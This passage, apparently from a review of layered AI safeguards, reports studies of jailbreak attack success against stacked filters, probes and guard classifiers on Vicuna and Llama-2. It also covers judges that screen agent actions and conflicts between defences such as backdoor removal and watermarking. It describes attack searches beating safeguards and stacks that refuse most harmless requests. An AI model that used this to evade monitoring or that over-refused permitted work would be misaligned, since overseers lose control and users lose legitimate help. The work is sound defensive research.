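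Repeated grading doesn't reveal errors the grader makes consistently. One of the researchers therefore labelled 618 answers, mostly difficult ones, without seeing the automated graders' verdicts. The researcher judged 494 to be harmful and the automated graders judged 402 to be, so the published attack success rates may be somewhat low. With the human labels, the correlation between attacks on the undefended model was 0.594, and no pair without the guard had a higher correlation.

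### When every safeguard sees the same prompt

In one repetition, Alotaibi and Ahmed tested every safeguard on the same 800 prompts, which came from the searches against the undefended model and each of the seven safeguards.

| Safeguard | Prompts blocked | Attack success | Correlation with no safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood filter | 0 | 73.5% | 1.000 |
| Early-layer probe | 0 | 73.5% | 1.000 |
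| Anomaly filter | 7 | 72.8% | 0.981 |
| Middle-layer probe | 30 | 71.1% | 0.942 |
| Priming prompt | Does not block | 71.3% | 0.645 |
| Aggregator | Does not block | 57.0% | 0.440 |
| Guard classifier | 786 | 1.4% | 0.071 |

The likelihood filter and the early-layer probe have a correlation of exactly 1 with each other, but neither blocked a single prompt, so the correlation is not evidence of a common weakness. We can see this from the last column, which is why any test of shared prompts should include the undefended model.

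A safeguard with a high block rate may still provide little protection. On Llama-2, the middle-layer probe blocked 514 of the 800 prompts, but most of those would have failed without the probe. Its results had a correlation of 0.965 with those of the undefended model.

### The assembled stack

Alotaibi and Ahmed then attacked several combinations as complete systems. The "predicted" column below is the share of requests for which the separate attacks had beaten every member of the combination.

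| Combination | Measured | Predicted | Best member alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven | 2% | 2% | 3% |
| Six, without the guard | 57% | 47% | 65% |
| Likelihood filter and anomaly filter | 72% | 65% | 72% |
| Middle-layer and early-layer probes | 75% | 67% | 73% |
| Middle-layer probe and priming prompt | 76% | 67% | 73% |
| Anomaly filter and aggregator | 66% | 59% | 65% |

Every combination without the guard failed more often than predicted. The six-member stack failed 10 points more often, a gap that chance differences between requests are unlikely to explain (p = 0.0018). A developer who tested each member separately would have expected the stack to improve on the best member by 17 points, but it improved by only 7. None of the four pairs did better than its stronger member.

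Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap to interactions between the members, but their own control suggests that a gap of about the same size would appear even if the safeguards did nothing. For a success rate of 74% and a correlation of 0.62, the joint failure formula implies that two separate attacks on the undefended model both succeed on about 67% of requests. A pair of safeguards that do nothing would therefore have a predicted rate of 67% and a measured rate of 74%, a gap of 7 points. The gaps for the four real pairs range from 7 to 9 points.

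The prediction is too low because an attack search sometimes fails by chance. If one of two separate searches fails, the prediction counts the request as safe, but an attacker has to succeed only once against the assembled pair. With six searches, one is more likely to fail. The safeguards may also weaken each other, but this comparison can't show whether they do. Under either explanation, developers should attack the assembled stack instead of combining separate results.

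### Harmless requests that only the stack refuses

A stack refuses a harmless request if any member does. For two filters with over-refusal rates r₁ and r₂,

P(at least one refuses) = r₁ + r₂ − P(both refuse).

Two filters together refuse fewer harmless requests when their mistaken refusals overlap. If each filter refuses 10% of harmless requests, the pair refuses 19% when their refusals are independent and 14.5% when the correlation between them is 0.5.

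Alotaibi and Ahmed tested Vicuna with 100 harmless requests. The undefended model refused 8, the guard 26 and the priming prompt 39. Tested separately, the seven safeguards refused 60 different requests between them, fewer than the 81 expected if their refusals were independent. But the stack refused 83, including 23 that no safeguard had refused alone.

This is better evidence of a real interaction than the results under attack, because testing harmless requests involves no search that might fail by chance. The guard isn't the main cause, since the other six safeguards refused 56 requests separately and 82 together. Alotaibi and Ahmed point to the priming prompt and the aggregator, which both change how the model generates its answer instead of blocking the request. The model may answer a slightly garbled request under ordinary instructions but refuse it when the instructions also encourage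 refusal. Testing only the priming prompt and the aggregator together on the same 100 requests would check this.

These figures give little reason to prefer the full stack to the guard alone. Adding the other six safeguards to the guard reduced successful attacks from 9 to 7 out of 300, but it raised over-refusal from 26% to 83%. On another set of 400 harmless requests, the full stack refused all but two. The six might be more useful against the rewriting attacker, which got past the guard more often, but the study gives no result for the full stack against it.

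### How far the results carry

The undefended Llama-2 model gave a harmful answer only 15% of the time. With so few successes, the correlations between repetitions of the attacks were 0.50, 0.24 and 0.17, which are too scattered to serve as a standard. After two repetitions, Alotaibi and Ahmed had only the 0.50, and no pair of safeguards exceeded it. The third repetition added the two lower values, so that apparently clear result no longer held. Difficulty also explained less of the association on Llama-2 than on Vicuna (34% compared with 71%).

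The full stack stopped all 300 attacks on Llama-2, but it also refused every harmless request, and the undefended model had already refused half of them. Without the guard, 6.3% of attacks succeeded, compared with 1.3% predicted from separate attacks and 5.3% for the priming prompt alone.

Separate searches for attack prompts, one with the aggregator and one without, gave a misleading result on Llama-2. Attack success was 50% with the aggregator and 15% without it. When Alotaibi and Ahmed tested both versions on the prompts found with the aggregator, attack success was 53% with it and 42% without it, a difference that could be chance. Most of the aggregator's apparent harm came from the search, which had produced stronger prompts when the aggregator was present.

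Both models are old and small, and the study tests only single-message attacks on one stack of safeguards in one order. A different order could give different results, because some safeguards change what later ones receive. Stronger safeguards also fail less often, so measuring how their failures correlate in a good modern stack would take far more attacks.

### When overlapping layers still help

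Correlated safeguards can be worth combining if each stops a useful share of attacks. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested safeguards that check an AI agent's proposed actions, such as deleting a database, before the agent carries them out. One layer was a set of 174 fixed rules that match patterns in the text of an action, and the others were language models acting as judges. The table shows how many of 560 dangerous actions these safeguards missed.

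| Combination | Missed by each | Missed by both | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 5.2% | 1.1% |
| Rules and one judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.3% | 1.4% |

The two judges have a correlation of about 0.43, and together they miss almost five times as many actions as independent judges would. Adding the second judge still halves the misses. The rules are slightly less accurate than the second judge, but adding them cuts the misses to about an eighth.

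Yang converts joint miss rates into an equivalent number of independent layers:

n = ln P(all miss) / ln g,

where g is the geometric mean of the separate miss rates. The two filters from the start of this section, with separate rates of 20% and a joint rate of 12%, are worth 1.3 independent layers. If sending an action to a human for review counts as a miss, any two of Yang's judges are worth about 1.2 to 1.4, while the rules and one judge are worth 1.9 to 2.1. Using judges from different companies didn't solve the problem, as an OpenAI model and a DeepSeek model had a correlation of 0.50.

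A layer's accuracy alone was a poor guide to what it would add. For each possible set of three judges, Yang counted the dangerous actions that all three missed but an added layer caught. Across the four sets, the rule layer caught 86 and the remaining judge caught 22. Yang then added more rules, which lowered the rule layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%. Its count stayed at 86 because the judges were already catching the actions that the new rules covered.

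The advantage of the rules depends partly on how researchers count referrals to a human. If a referral counts as a catch, the totals are 31 for the rules and 21 for the remaining judge. One judge referred 47 of the 560 dangerous actions, so its miss rate is 1.4% if referrals count as catches and 9.8% if they count as misses. The right definition depends on whether someone is available to review the referrals.

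The tests included no attacker who adapted to these safeguards, and someone who knew the rules could write an action that matches none of them. The rules missed 52.9% of the dangerous actions in one set, which covered subjects they were not written for, such as cloud systems. On a set of actions from another research team, the combined result of the rules and a judge was only about halfway between what complete overlap and independence would produce. Yang found no correlation between the rules and the judges on the main data, but could not establish that they were independent.

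### Predicting which defences conflict

Testing every combination is expensive, so Duddu, Zhang and Asokan (2025), in *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts*, propose a quick check called Def\Con. It requires only a description of two defences and the order in which developers apply them:

1. If both act at the same stage (before, during or after training), predict a conflict when the later one changes the whole model or dataset, because it may overwrite the earlier one.
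2. If they act at different stages, predict a conflict when the earlier one relies on something that the later one removes.

Watermarking shows how the second kind of conflict arises. An owner can train an image classifier to give a chosen answer whenever a picture contains a certain mark, and later use this response to prove ownership. This hidden response to a trigger is a backdoor, so further training to remove backdoors also removes the watermark. In one test, such training reduced the share of marked pictures that got the chosen answer from 99.9% to 10.2%, about the same as for a model without a watermark.

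Duddu and colleagues tried the check on 30 new combinations of defences for image classifiers, and it gave the right answer for 27. Always predicting "compatible" would have been right for 22. Balanced accuracy is a fairer measure because it averages the accuracy for compatible and conflicting combinations. The check's balanced accuracy was 81%, and 86% after different settings resolved one of the conflicts. Always giving the same answer would score 50%. A simpler rule, that defences are compatible only if they act at different stages, scored 36%.

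They also report 90% on eight combinations from earlier research, compared with 40% for the simpler rule. They had used earlier research to develop the check, so the 30 new combinations are a better test.

All five conflicts that the check predicted among the 30 new combinations were real, but three of the 25 combinations it passed also had conflicts, so a combination that passes still needs to be tested. In one of these three, the first defence trained the model to resist deliberately altered images, and the second removed some of the model's parameters to disable backdoors. Accuracy on altered images fell from 77% to 46% on one dataset and from 37% to zero on the other.

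This study included no tests on language models, and the check may be too pessimistic for some of their defences. It always predicts a conflict when two defences retrain the whole model one after the other. Meng and colleagues tested 144 cases, about two-thirds of them roughly of this kind, and found only 57 conflicts in total. The check also cannot detect redundancy. Two copies of the same filter would pass because neither undoes the other.
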